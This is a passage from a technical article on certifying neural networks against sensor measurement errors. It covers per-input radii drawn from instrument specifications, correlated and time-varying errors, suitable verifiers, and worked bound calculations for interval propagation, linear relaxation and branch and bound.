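For a certificate, the sum is usually the better choice. Suppose drift adds 3 m, temperature 2 m, calibration 1 m and noise 2 m. Every component is within its stated range, but the total of 8 m is outside the 6.2 m radius, so the certificate gives no guarantee. The 95% is also an average over many instruments and conditions. A particular range finder with the same drift, temperature and calibration errors is 6 m off before noise, and nearly half of its readings would be off by more than 6.2 m. The root-sum-square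 radius makes more sense if noise dominates, or if robustness can't be proved at the larger radius and the certificate states its confidence level. It assumes that the components are independent, which they are not if they share a cause.

### Absolute and relative errors

Manufacturers may give accuracy as a fixed amount, a percentage of the reading or a percentage of the range. Two sensors that are both "accurate to 1%" can therefore need very different radii. For a range finder that measures up to 200 m:

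| Specification | Radius at 10 m | Radius at 100 m | Radius at 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| ±1% of reading | 0.1 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| ±1% of range | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |

The first and third specifications give the same radius for every data point. The second gives a relative budget, in which the radius is a fixed fraction of the measured value: ε_i = p|x̂_i|, where p is 0.01 for an error of 1%. The engineer has to recalculate these radii for each data point.

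Relative budgets are convenient because one percentage can serve for inputs in any unit, but they depend on where the scale starts. One per cent of 20 °C is 0.2 °C, but one per cent of the same temperature in kelvins is equivalent to 2.9 °C. The problem is worse for bearings, where a 1% budget gives 359° a radius 359 times larger than that of 1°, even though the two directions are almost the same. At a reading of zero, the radius is also zero, although real sensors still have some error there.

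Normalisation can reduce a relative radius to zero without anyone noticing. If the software subtracts the average from each reading, an average reading becomes zero, and so does any percentage of it. An engineer should therefore calculate a relative radius in physical units and normalise it afterwards. Even then, a relative budget only suits quantities with a natural zero, such as distance or speed, and it needs a fixed amount added to cover small readings.

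### From a specification to a normalised radius

JCGM gives the example of a digital voltmeter whose manufacturer's specification combines two of these forms. Between one and two years after calibration, the voltmeter's accuracy on its 1 V range is 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the range. For a reading of 0.928571 V taken 20 months after calibration, the first part is 13 microvolts (µV) and the second is 2 µV, so the limit is 15 µV.

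This limit doesn't include the scatter between repeated readings. In the example, the reading is an average of several observations, and scatter gives it a standard uncertainty of 12 µV. JCGM converts the 15 µV limit into a standard uncertainty of 8.7 µV and combines it with the 12 µV by root-sum-square, which coincidentally also gives 15 µV. With a coverage factor of 2, the radius would be about 30 µV. Adding the 15 µV limit to twice the 12 µV uncertainty gives 39 µV instead.

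Both figures are too small if the network reads individual values instead of averages. JCGM doesn't give the number of observations, but if there were ten, the standard deviation of a single reading would be 12 µV times the square root of 10, or 38 µV. Multiplying this by 2.26, the factor for ten observations, and adding the 15 µV limit would give a radius of 101 µV.

The last step is to convert the radius into the network's units. Suppose the training data ran from 0.5 V to 1.0 V and the software normalises each reading by subtracting the average and dividing by the range of 0.5 V. The subtraction moves the reading and the true value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Only the division matters:

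ε_i = 0.000101 V / 0.5 V ≈ 0.0002

A uniform radius of 0.01 in normalised units would allow an error of 5 mV, about 50 times as much as this voltmeter needs.

The voltmeter may be only one part of the measurement. If the thermometer it reads outputs 10 mV/°C, a voltmeter error of 101 µV corresponds to only about 0.01 °C. The thermometer's own error is probably much larger, and the radius would have to include it too.

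### The two-standard-deviation rule

For sensors with Gaussian noise, Everett and colleagues propose simply setting ε_i = 2σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of sensor i's error. They note that robot sensor datasheets routinely include σ_i. They describe the result as covering the worst case with 95% confidence, but acknowledge that Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so full robustness would require an infinite radius.

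The rule is easy to apply and ties the radius to the sensor, but its 95% coverage applies to each input separately. A certificate covers the true data point only if every input is within its radius. For five independent sensors, the probability of this is 0.9545⁵, or about 79%. To reach 95% for all five together, each sensor needs a probability of about 99%, which requires a radius of 2.57σ.

| Independent inputs | All within 2σ | Radius needed for 95% jointly |
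|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.96σ |
| 3 | 87% | 2.39σ |
| 5 | 79% | 2.57σ |
| 10 | 63% | 2.80σ |
| 100 | 1% | 3.47σ |

Under the corrected rule, the radius for 100 inputs is less than twice the radius for one. The correction hardly depends on whether the errors are independent, because 2.58σ is enough for five Gaussian errors however closely they are related.

The rule also assumes that the errors average zero. If a sensor has a bias of one standard deviation, 2σ covers its error only 84% of the time, not 95%. A σ measured over a few minutes in a laboratory leaves out most of the drift and temperature effects, so doubling it may give a radius that is far too small. A manufacturer may also not provide σ at all; the voltmeter specification, for instance, has neither a standard deviation nor a confidence level.

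Even if the certified set does contain the true values 95% of the time, that may be too low for a system that runs continuously. With ten data points a second and independent errors, the true values would fall outside the set about once every two seconds. Reducing this to once an hour for five sensors would require radii of about 4.5σ. That far from the mean, the Gaussian shape is mostly an assumption. JCGM cautions that levels of confidence close to 100% are especially uncertain because they depend on the extremes of a distribution, which few people have measured.

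The label can still be correct when the true data point is outside the set. Suppose the bounds in the three-sensor example (10 m, 2.5 m/s and 0.5°) are each two standard deviations, and the errors are independent. All three errors are within their bounds 87% of the time, and the certificate guarantees the label only in those cases. But the score has a standard deviation of 0.56, by the same root-sum-square method with each sensor's standard deviation multiplied by its weight. The margin of 2.0 is about 3.6 times as large, so the errors would change the label only about 0.02% of the time.

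That calculation is exact for a linear score with Gaussian errors. For a real network, it is only an approximation, because the formula replaces the network with a straight-line estimate around the measured data point and would miss a sharp bend nearby. JCGM found an inconsistency in its own advice on curved functions and was circulating an amendment in December 2025. The calculation is therefore a useful supplement to a certificate over the whole set, but it can't replace one.

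### What outsiders need to check a budget

Someone outside the project should be able to recalculate every radius without asking the people who chose it. Metrologists already have a format for this, which they call an uncertainty budget. It is a statement of how each part of the uncertainty was worked out, whereas a per-input budget is only the list of radii that results. JCGM recommends that it include the assumed distributions, any correlations and the coverage factor. For a robustness certificate, the record also has to explain how the radius was converted into the network's units. An entry for the voltmeter might look like this:

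| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Voltage, in volts |
| Source | Manufacturer's accuracy specification (with version and date) and ten repeated readings |
| Components | Limit of 15 µV; noise with a standard deviation of 38 µV |
| Method | Limit plus 2.26 standard deviations of noise |
| Confidence | About 95% or higher for this input alone, if the noise is Gaussian |
| Operating conditions | 1 V range, one to two years after calibration, within the rated temperatures |
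| Radius | 101 µV at a reading of 0.928571 V |
| Normalisation | Divided by 0.5 V, giving 0.0002 |

The certificate depends on the sensor's operating conditions, which are easy to leave out. Two years after calibration, this specification no longer applies, so the radius is no longer justified, even though the proof is still mathematically correct. The certificate depends equally on the specification's level of confidence. JCGM advises against writing a standard uncertainty with ±, because readers tend to assume that the symbol implies a high level of confidence. If "±2 m" is one standard deviation and readers take it as a firm limit, about a third of Gaussian errors will exceed that limit.

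The record should also include the joint confidence level for the whole budget and the date the team fixed the radii. If a radius changed after a failed proof, the record should include both values and the evidence for the change. An outsider can then tell whether the team corrected a sensor specification or reduced the radius until the verifier succeeded.

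## What if sensor errors move together, persist or exceed their specification?

Under the maximum norm, a per-input budget allows every combination of errors within the limits. This is reasonable when the sensors have nothing in common. But instruments that share a clock, a power supply or a calibration often err in the same direction at the same time, so the box of allowed data points includes many that the sensors could never produce.

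Suppose a ship has two range sensors, one at the bow and one at the stern, that measure the distance to the quay. Each can be off by up to 5 m. Up to 4 m of this error comes from a clock that both sensors use, so it is the same in both readings, and up to 1 m arises separately in each sensor. A docking network uses the difference between the readings to tell whether the ship is at an angle to the quay. The box allows one reading to be 5 m too long while the other is 5 m too short, which makes the difference wrong by 10 m. But the shared error cancels out, so the difference can actually be wrong by at most 2 m.

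If we plot the two errors against each other, the possible pairs form a hexagon. It is the square without the two opposite corners where the errors differ by more than 2 m, and it has 36% of the square's area.

A certificate for the whole box also covers the hexagon, but some proofs fail over the box that would succeed over the hexagon. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and falls by 0.3 for each metre of error in the difference between the two readings. The margin can fall by 3.0 over the box, so the proof fails, but by only 0.6 over the hexagon, so it succeeds there. If the network averages the two readings instead, using the hexagon doesn't help, because the average can be wrong by 5 m in either set. Whether a shared error is worth modelling therefore depends on how the network combines its inputs.

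### Error sources as the new inputs

The simplest remedy is to describe the independent sources of error and let the errors in the readings follow from them:

x = x̂ + Bu

Here each entry of u is one source, which can take any value from −1 to 1 regardless of the others. The matrix B has a row for each input and a column for each source. For the ship, it contains these numbers:

| Reading | Shared clock | Bow sensor's own error | Stern sensor's own error |
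|---|---|---|---|
| Bow | 4 m | 1 m | 0 |
| Stern | 4 m | 0 | 1 m |

Each row adds up to 5 m, the radius in the ordinary budget. If every input had one source of its own, B would be a diagonal matrix of the radii, which is the rescaling that turned unequal radii into equal ones.

Like that rescaling, this change is equivalent to adding a linear layer in front of the network. The layer computes x̂ + Bu from the sources. The sources form an ordinary box, so any verifier that can check a box can check correlated errors. For a linear score, the engineer adds up each source's effect over all the inputs before taking the absolute value. The clock's effect is 4 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.3 = 0, and the two individual errors contribute 0.3 each, which gives the fall of 0.6.

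The same problem arises in images when brightness changes, because it shifts all the pixels together, much as a shared bias shifts several readings. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, explain that enclosing such changes in a box causes too many false alarms, and that adding a first layer to the network preserves the dependence between pixels. Because brightness is a single source of change, a verifier can split its range into short pieces and prove each one separately. Their method chooses the size of each piece using its results on earlier ones. Given 90 minutes, it certified on average at least 96% of the largest provable range, compared with about three quarters for standard ways of splitting.

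One drawback of adding a layer is that the verifier no longer checks the file that runs in service. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to the common practice of merging networks before verification. It presents a new version of the language used to state properties in the yearly competition. Formulas in this version can add, subtract and multiply inputs, so an engineer can write the hexagon as the usual box plus a limit of 2 m on the difference between the two errors. The network file stays unchanged, but the verifier has to support such a formula.

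### Ellipsoids from the covariance of the errors

Sometimes an engineer has no list of sources, only many recorded errors from a calibration. The covariance matrix Σ summarises them. Its diagonal holds each sensor's variance (the squared standard deviation), and the other entries record how far two sensors' errors rise and fall together. It defines an ellipsoid around the measured data point:

(x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ r²

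If the ship's errors are Gaussian with an average of zero and standard deviations of half their limits (2 m for the clock and 0.5 m for each sensor's own error), an ellipse with r = 2.45 contains 95% of them. It allows an error of about 5.0 m in either reading but only 1.7 m in their difference. It leaves out some errors that the specification permits, such as 5 m in one reading and 3 m in the other, which occur when all three sources reach their limits.

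With many inputs, an ellipsoid has to allow large errors in individual readings. To contain 95% of Gaussian errors in 100 inputs, r has to be about 11.2, so any single reading can be off by 11 standard deviations as long as the others compensate. A box needs only about 3.5 standard deviations per input for the same coverage. The ellipsoid still has the smaller volume, but a network that relies heavily on one input may be easier to certify over the box.

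The covariance has to describe the sensor errors, not the data. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* used the covariance of the data to build its perturbation set for spam detection, which would be a mistake for sensors. Altitude and air pressure are strongly related in any flight recording, but a radar altimeter and a pressure gauge have largely unrelated errors. An ellipsoid built from the flight data would exclude the disagreements between the two instruments that a faulty reading causes.

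### Which verifiers accept which shape?

Almost every verifier accepts a box, but tools differ in what else they can represent. Kaulen and colleagues describe two families of tools in the 2025 competition that suit correlated errors. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, the shapes produced by applying a matrix to a box, as x̂ + Bu does. NNV and nnenum use star sets. Star sets are also built by adding vectors scaled by variable amounts, but they allow additional linear constraints on those amounts.

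*Mixed-integer* verifiers are a natural choice for handling several separate regions at once. They translate the network into linear equations and yes-or-no variables. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents one that accepts any union of polytopes (shapes with flat faces).

Many fast verifiers handle the curved surface of an ellipsoid badly. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN* that these tools enclose a Euclidean ball in a box while they compute their bounds, which can make the perturbation up to √n times larger for n inputs. On an image network with 2.47 million parameters, α,β-CROWN's main methods certified between 2.5% and 6% of the images against Euclidean perturbations, while SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% by taking account of the ball's shape. It borrows from semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that captures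 how inputs vary together but becomes very slow on large networks.

| Set of possible errors | Suitable verifiers |
|---|---|
| Box | Nearly all |
| Error sources, x̂ + Bu | CORA, PyRAT, NNV, nnenum; others with an added layer |
| Box with linear limits on combinations of inputs | NNV, nnenum, mixed-integer verifiers |
| Several separate boxes | Mixed-integer verifiers; others with one proof per box |
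| Ellipsoid | SDP-CROWN and slower semidefinite verifiers |

An added layer also lets a verifier that only accepts balls check a tilted ellipsoid. If L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ, the ellipsoid consists of the points x̂ + rLz for all z in the Euclidean ball of radius 1, so the layer computes x̂ + rLz and the verifier checks the ball of z values. This is useful because some papers call a ball an ellipsoid. The "ellipsoidal" input set in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, has the same radius in every direction.

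### Inputs that software calculates from readings

Many networks take inputs that are calculated from sensor readings, not measured directly. Suppose a program calculates speed from two positions taken one second apart, each accurate to ±10 m. If the first position is 10 m too low and the second is 10 m too high, the speed is wrong by 20 m/s. Halving the interval doubles this error, so with positions taken 0.1 seconds apart it could reach 200 m/s.

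The real velocity error may be far smaller. If 9 m of the position error is a bias that hardly changes within a second, it cancels when two readings a second apart are subtracted, leaving a velocity error of at most 2 m/s. An engineer can use this smaller bound only if the sensor's specification separates slow errors from fast ones.

An input calculated from sensor readings also shares their errors. If the network reads both the latest position and the speed calculated from two position readings, and the latest position is 10 m too high, the speed error lies between 0 and 20 m/s. A box with radii of 10 m and 20 m/s would still include a speed that is 20 m/s too low. Treating the two position readings as the error sources avoids this, and the matrix B can represent the subtraction because it is linear.

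Complicated calculations may not fit into any layer. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) verified two small networks that recognise faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. The networks read a histogram rather than the sensor signals themselves. A Python program produces the histogram by estimating the friction in the wheel, finding the moments when the friction jumps, and counting the jumps by size.

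No tool could calculate which histograms a given sensor error might produce, so Longuet and colleagues disturbed each recording ten times and drew a box around the ten resulting histograms. Marabou, a complete verifier for networks of this kind, then checked the whole box. They point out that the box can miss some possible histograms and include impossible ones. Using 100 disturbed recordings instead of ten widened the box by only about 2%, which suggests that ten were a fair sample of random noise, but a sample can still miss the worst case. The proof therefore covers the network's response to histograms in the box, but the link from sensor error to histogram has only been tested.

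### Errors over a window of time

Networks that estimate wear or battery charge often read the last 30 or so values from each sensor, and verification treats each value as a separate input. If all 30 get a radius of 1 °C, the box allows the error to jump between +1 °C and −1 °C at every step. The box also includes a constant bias of 1 °C, so a certificate for the box covers that bias. But for a network that reacts to changes in temperature, a constant bias leaves the difference between consecutive readings unaffected, while other errors in the box can alter it by up to 2 °C.

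The matrix B can describe these patterns separately:

| Error during the window | Number of sources | Effect on the 30 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 1 | The same shift in all of them |
| Steady drift | 1 | A shift that grows from the first to the last |
| Wrong scale factor | 1 | A shift proportional to each reading |
| Fresh noise | 30 | An independent shift in each |
| Single spike | 1 | A large shift at one unknown step, so 30 cases to check |

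Names for these patterns vary. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset over the whole window, which is reasonable if the sensor drifts slowly relative to the window's length. Longuet and colleagues model a degrading sensor with a linear trend. In their tests, a trend had little effect on the labels, but changing a recording's scale by more than 2% affected them strongly. This is probably because a slow trend barely alters the sudden jumps that the histogram counts, while rescaling changes the size of every jump.

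Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, used the NNV tool to verify networks that read 30-step windows of sensor data. They disturbed either one sensor quantity or all of them, at a single step or throughout the window. Their first network estimates a battery's charge from five quantities, including voltage, current and temperature. They required the estimate to stay within 5% of the true charge over 100 consecutive windows.

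| Disturbance | Result at 1% noise | Result at 2.5% noise | Time per window at 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity, last step | All robust | All robust | 0.7 s |
| One quantity, all steps | All robust | All robust | 21 s |
| All quantities, last step | All robust | None proved | 0.8 s |
| All quantities, all steps | All robust | None proved | 36 s |

Disturbing one quantity remained harmless even at 10%. Disturbing earlier steps didn't change these results, and Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step influences the estimate most. For a network like this, persistence may matter less than whether several sensors err at once. The team used an incomplete version of NNV's method, so "none proved" doesn't mean they found counterexamples.

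Their other network estimates the remaining life of a jet engine. When the team disturbed one sensor's last reading, they could certify only 13% of the windows at any noise level. This seems to be mainly because the estimates were poor to begin with. Disturbing that sensor throughout the window reduced the figure to 8% at the highest noise level, so the earlier readings did matter for this network.

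In all these experiments, the error varies independently at each step. Pal and colleagues did not test a constant bias on its own, although star sets could represent one with a single variable. They also left out the case where all 17 of the engine's quantities are disturbed at every step, because it took too long and they considered such noise unlikely. Independent noise on every quantity may well be unlikely, but a fault in a shared power supply could affect many sensors for hours. If that fault were modeled as a shared bias, there would be one source of error instead of 510 (17 quantities × 30 steps), which would probably be much easier to verify.

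### From one decision to a feedback loop

A certificate for one data point covers one decision. When a network steers a vehicle, each decision changes where the vehicle goes, which changes the next reading and the next decision. Suppose a certificate guarantees that sensor errors change the vehicle's turn rate by at most half a degree per second. If the error persists and nothing corrects it, the heading can be 10° off after 20 seconds, even though every decision was within its tolerance. Conversely, a wrong decision may be harmless if the vehicle corrects it a moment later, so the vehicle can be safe even when some of its decisions aren't robust.

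Verifying the closed loop requires a model of how the vehicle moves. A separate competition focuses on closed-loop behaviour, whereas VNN-COMP checks a network by itself (Sasaki and colleagues, 2026).

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes sensor error in the control loop, with a separate error bound for each quantity the controller reads. The errors can take any values within these bounds at every moment. The method works backwards from a failure, such as a collision, to calculate every starting state from which some sequence of errors could cause it. All other starting states are safe for any errors within these bounds, whether they are a constant bias, fresh noise or anything in between.

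The first example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a simple formula then sets the steering. The team measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. They proved that the aircraft would stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds for bounds containing up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With slightly wider bounds, containing 99.7%, the controller was unsafe, but different steering settings were still safe.

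That leaves 0.32% of errors outside the proof. If the camera took ten images a second and these large errors were independent, about 47% of the 20-second runs would include at least one. However, a single bad estimate would rarely push an aircraft off the runway.

The second example, a lunar rover driving in the dark, has radii that grow with time. For every second since the rover last used its headlights, its position error increases by 0.1 m and its heading error by 0.02 radians, or about 1.1°. A neural network steers the rover. Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to find the range of commands the network might give under each set of errors, then calculated where those commands could take the rover. The per-input budget is one component of this larger proof, which they used to work out how long the rover could safely drive before turning its lights back on.

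Random testing would have been a poor substitute. For the controller that the network was trained to imitate, 10,000 simulated runs from each starting state failed to identify many of the states from which the worst errors cause a collision. The method's main weakness is that it divides the possible states into a grid. This is feasible for a rover with two position coordinates and a heading, but the grid quickly becomes too large as quantities are added.

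Some proofs about feedback loops don't cover sensor error. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, acts on the vehicle's next state, but the controller always reads the current state exactly. An engineer could include sensor error by proving a bound on how much it can change the controller's commands and adding that bound to the disturbance. The bound would have to hold at every state the vehicle might reach, which requires far more than a certificate around one data point.

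### Failed sensors, false signals and rare large errors

A certificate guarantees nothing about errors beyond its radii. Sensors can fail in ways that no accuracy specification covers, such as freezing at their last value, losing the signal in a tunnel or picking up a false signal from an attacker.

One response is to certify robustness to sensor failures directly. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) belongs to a line of work that limits how many inputs change but not by how much. With a box verifier, an engineer can get a similar guarantee by setting one sensor's radius to its full range, keeping the others at their normal radii, and repeating the proof for each sensor.

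Such proofs will often fail because a network that needs each of its sensors can't be relied on when one has failed. In the earlier three-sensor example, normal errors use 1.55 of the margin of 2.0. A distance sensor stuck 100 m from the true value could lower the score difference by another 5.0.

Redundant sensors can keep the error small before it reaches the network. If three sensors measure the same distance and the software uses the middle reading, one can fail completely and the middle reading will still lie between those of the two working sensors, so its error stays within their radius. An average is less safe, since a sensor that reads 300 m too high would raise it by 100 m.

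Comparing sensors can also limit the size of undetected faults. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance and have the ship's error limits, up to 4 m from a shared clock and up to 1 m from each sensor itself. Healthy readings never differ by more than 2 m, so a larger difference should raise an alarm. If there is no alarm and at most one sensor is faulty, the healthy reading is within 5 m of the truth and the other is within 2 m of the healthy one. Neither is off by more than 7 m, and an engineer can certify the network for that radius.

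However, this check can't detect a fault in the shared clock. If the clock makes both readings 400 m too long, they still agree to within 2 m. Comparing three satellite receivers, or taking their middle reading, also fails if all three pick up the same false signal. Redundancy works best between instruments that measure in different ways, such as a satellite receiver and a wheel sensor.

A monitor can also compare each reading with the value expected from the other sensors. *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs its 12 sensor signals and measures the mismatch between the reconstructed and real signals. The mismatch grew steadily as the researchers increased an offset added to any one channel, and also grew when they weakened a signal. Large single faults are therefore detectable, but healthy signals also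 produce some mismatch, so a small fault can be indistinguishable from normal variation. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch small faults would cause false alarms.

An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. If software rejects any position more than 5 m from where it expects the vehicle to be, a false signal that shifts the position by 1 m each second can pass every check and put the position 600 m off after ten minutes. Comparing the position with the total distance recorded by the wheels would catch this sooner, as long as the attacker can't also alter that reading. The system also needs a safe response to an alarm, such as stopping or handing control to a person, and the network's certificate doesn't cover that response.

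## How does a verifier check unequal radii?

Almost every verifier accepts a box with unequal sides, so a per-input budget needs no special algorithm. But the radii affect how tight the verifier's bounds are and how long a proof takes.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand:

- h_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)
- h_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)
- y = h_2 − h_1

ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in these networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The measured input is (1, 1), where y = 1, and the property to verify is y > 0. With the budget ε = (0.5, 0.1), x_1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and x_2 lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

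If x_1 is at least as large as x_2, y simplifies to 2x_2 − 1, which is at least 0.8. If x_1 is smaller, h_1 is zero and y = x_1 + x_2 − 1, which is lowest at (0.5, 0.9), where it equals 0.4. The true minimum is therefore 0.4, and the property holds. The property fails with a uniform radius of 0.5, because y = 0 at (0.5, 0.5). That counterexample needs an error of 0.5 in x_2, five times its budget.

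This calculation needed two cases because one neuron could be on or off. With 100 such neurons there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so verifiers start with faster methods that compute only a lower bound on the minimum.

### Interval propagation

The fastest method works out the range of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before it. If the first layer has weights W and constants b, its values before ReLU lie in

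Wx̂ + b ± |W|ε

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. Each neuron's range extends either side of its centre by the sum of the radii, each multiplied by the size of its weight.

All the first-layer weights in the example are 1 or −1, so each neuron's range extends 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 on either side of its center. Before ReLU, the first neuron ranges from −0.6 to 0.6 and the second from 0.4 to 1.6. After ReLU, h_1 is at most 0.6 and h_2 is at least 0.4, so y ≥ 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. This bound is below zero, so the result is inconclusive.

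The bound is loose because it combines values that can't occur together. For h_2 to be 0.4, x_1 has to be 0.5, but for h_1 to be 0.6, x_1 has to be 1.5. In a deeper network, such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids much of this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. CROWN is the best-known version, and α,β-CROWN builds on it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it replaces each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose a neuron's value z before ReLU lies between l and u:

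- If l is at least zero, ReLU changes nothing, so the line z is exact.
- If u is at most zero, the result is always zero.
- If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is undecided. ReLU(z) then lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

In the example, the second neuron is always positive, so h_2 = x_1 + x_2 − 1 exactly. The first is undecided, with l = −0.6 and u = 0.6, so h_1 ≤ 0.5(x_1 − x_2) + 0.3. Subtracting this upper line from h_2 gives a lower bound on y:

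y ≥ 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 − 1.3

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.3 over the box, at (0.5, 0.9). This lower bound proves the property and is only 0.1 below the true minimum.

For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works back to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its coefficient. It first needs l and u for every neuron, and it can get them by running the same procedure on that neuron. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. α,β-CROWN also adjusts each α to raise the bound, but that wouldn't help here because only the upper line for h_1 matters.

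### The dual-norm formula

Whatever the depth of the network, linear relaxation ends with a bound of the form y ≥ a·x + c, where a holds one coefficient per input. Everett and colleagues derive its minimum for a vector of radii. Any allowed data point is x̂ + ε ⊙ v, where the norm of v is at most 1, so

a·x = a·x̂ + (ε ⊙ a)·v

Only the last term depends on v. Its lowest possible value is −‖ε ⊙ a‖_q, where q is the dual of the norm p that defines the set, given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The certified lower bound is therefore

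a·x̂ + c − ‖ε ⊙ a‖_q

In the example, a·x̂ + c = 0.7 and ε ⊙ a = (0.25, 0.15):

| Norm that defines the set | Dual norm | Amount subtracted | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (p = ∞) | Sum of sizes (q = 1) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean (p = 2) | Euclidean (q = 2) | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Sum of sizes (p = 1) | Maximum (q = ∞) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues use an equivalent rule when the limits of the box are not equally far above and below the reading. They take the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative one.

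The bounds in the last two rows are looser than necessary because the lines for h_1 still come from the enclosing box. SDP-CROWN reduces this weakness. An ellipse with half-axes of 0.5 and 0.1 moves the first neuron by at most 0.51, whereas the box allows 0.6. Using the smaller range raises the Euclidean bound from 0.41 to 0.45, closer to the true minimum of 0.49.

Linear relaxation doesn't always give tighter bounds than intervals. Liu and colleagues use parallel upper and lower lines, which saves memory. If the output were h_1 alone, their lower line would be 0.5(x_1 − x_2), which falls to −0.3, while intervals correctly give 0. Their algorithm calculates both bounds at every layer and keeps the tighter one. For N layers of n neurons, the number of operations grows as Nn² for intervals and N²n³ for their relaxation. With five layers of 100 neurons, that is roughly 50,000 against 25 million,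 so adding the interval bounds takes almost no extra computation.

### Exact solvers

A mixed-integer solver gives each undecided neuron a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron in the example, the conditions are:

- h_1 ≥ 0
- h_1 ≥ x_1 − x_2
- h_1 ≤ 0.6d
- h_1 ≤ x_1 − x_2 + 0.6(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 forces h_1 to be zero, and d = 1 forces it to equal x_1 − x_2. The solver minimises y over both cases and finds the true minimum, 0.4.

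The radii appear in the limits on x_1 and x_2 and in the two constants of 0.6, which come from the neuron's range. Smaller radii tighten these constants and can remove some variables. The second neuron needs no variable because it is always positive.

An SMT solver, which reasons about logical conditions and arithmetic together, starts from the same limits. It checks whether any data point in the box has y ≤ 0, ruling out the cases in turn. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes both approaches as exact but very slow for large networks. α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks, after linear relaxation has narrowed the neurons' ranges.

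### Which input should branch and bound split?

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem, for instance on a neuron, and try again on the parts. In the example, assuming x_1 − x_2 is negative gives y ≥ 0.4, and assuming it is positive gives y ≥ 0.8, so a single split finds the exact minimum, 0.4.

The order in which the verifier visits the parts also affects its speed. Zhang and colleagues first visit the parts most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how far the bound is below zero and how many splits have been made. On 690 image problems, this was up to 80 times faster than existing methods. It helps most when the property is false, because proving a true property requires checking every part, whatever the order.

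The other way is to cut the box itself, and here unequal radii matter directly. Li and colleagues describe two rules. One cuts the longest side. The other cuts the input with the largest |a_i|(u_i − l_i), its width multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. The earlier three-sensor example shows how they can disagree:

| Input | Width of box | Coefficient size | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
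| Distance | 20 m | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Speed | 5 m/s | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Bearing | 1° | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The longest-side rule cuts distance, although speed has twice the effect on the bound. If someone changes the distance to kilometres, its width becomes 0.02 and the same rule cuts speed instead. The product doesn't change with the unit, because the coefficient grows by as much as the width shrinks. An engineer who keeps inputs in sensor units should therefore avoid the longest-side rule. (That example had a linear score, which needs no cuts at all, but the relaxation of a real network provides coefficients of the same kind.)

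In the two-neuron example, the products are 0.5 for x_1 and 0.3 for x_2. Cutting the range of x_1 in half raises the linear bound from 0.30 to 0.37, while cutting the range of x_2 raises it only to 0.35. A single cut would therefore be enough to prove y > 0.36 only if it were made on x_1.

Li and colleagues often prefer the product rule but acknowledge that it doesn't always help. An input can have a large coefficient simply because the network depends on it almost linearly. Splitting that input's range does little to tighten the relaxation, which was already accurate in that direction.

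Inputs with a radius of zero never need splitting. Halving every side of a box produces 32 smaller boxes when five inputs vary, and more than a billion when 30 do. Input splitting therefore suits networks with a few uncertain sensor readings much better than it suits images.

### How the radii affect tightness and cost

The same two-neuron network with four different budgets shows how much the radii matter:

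| Radii for x_1 and x_2 | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Swapping the radii 0.5 and 0.1 makes a true property false, since y falls to 0 when x_2 = 0.5. The interval bound is −0.2 before and after the swap, because it depends only on the sum of the two radii here. The linear relaxation bound changes, because the relaxation gives x_2 three times the coefficient of x_1.

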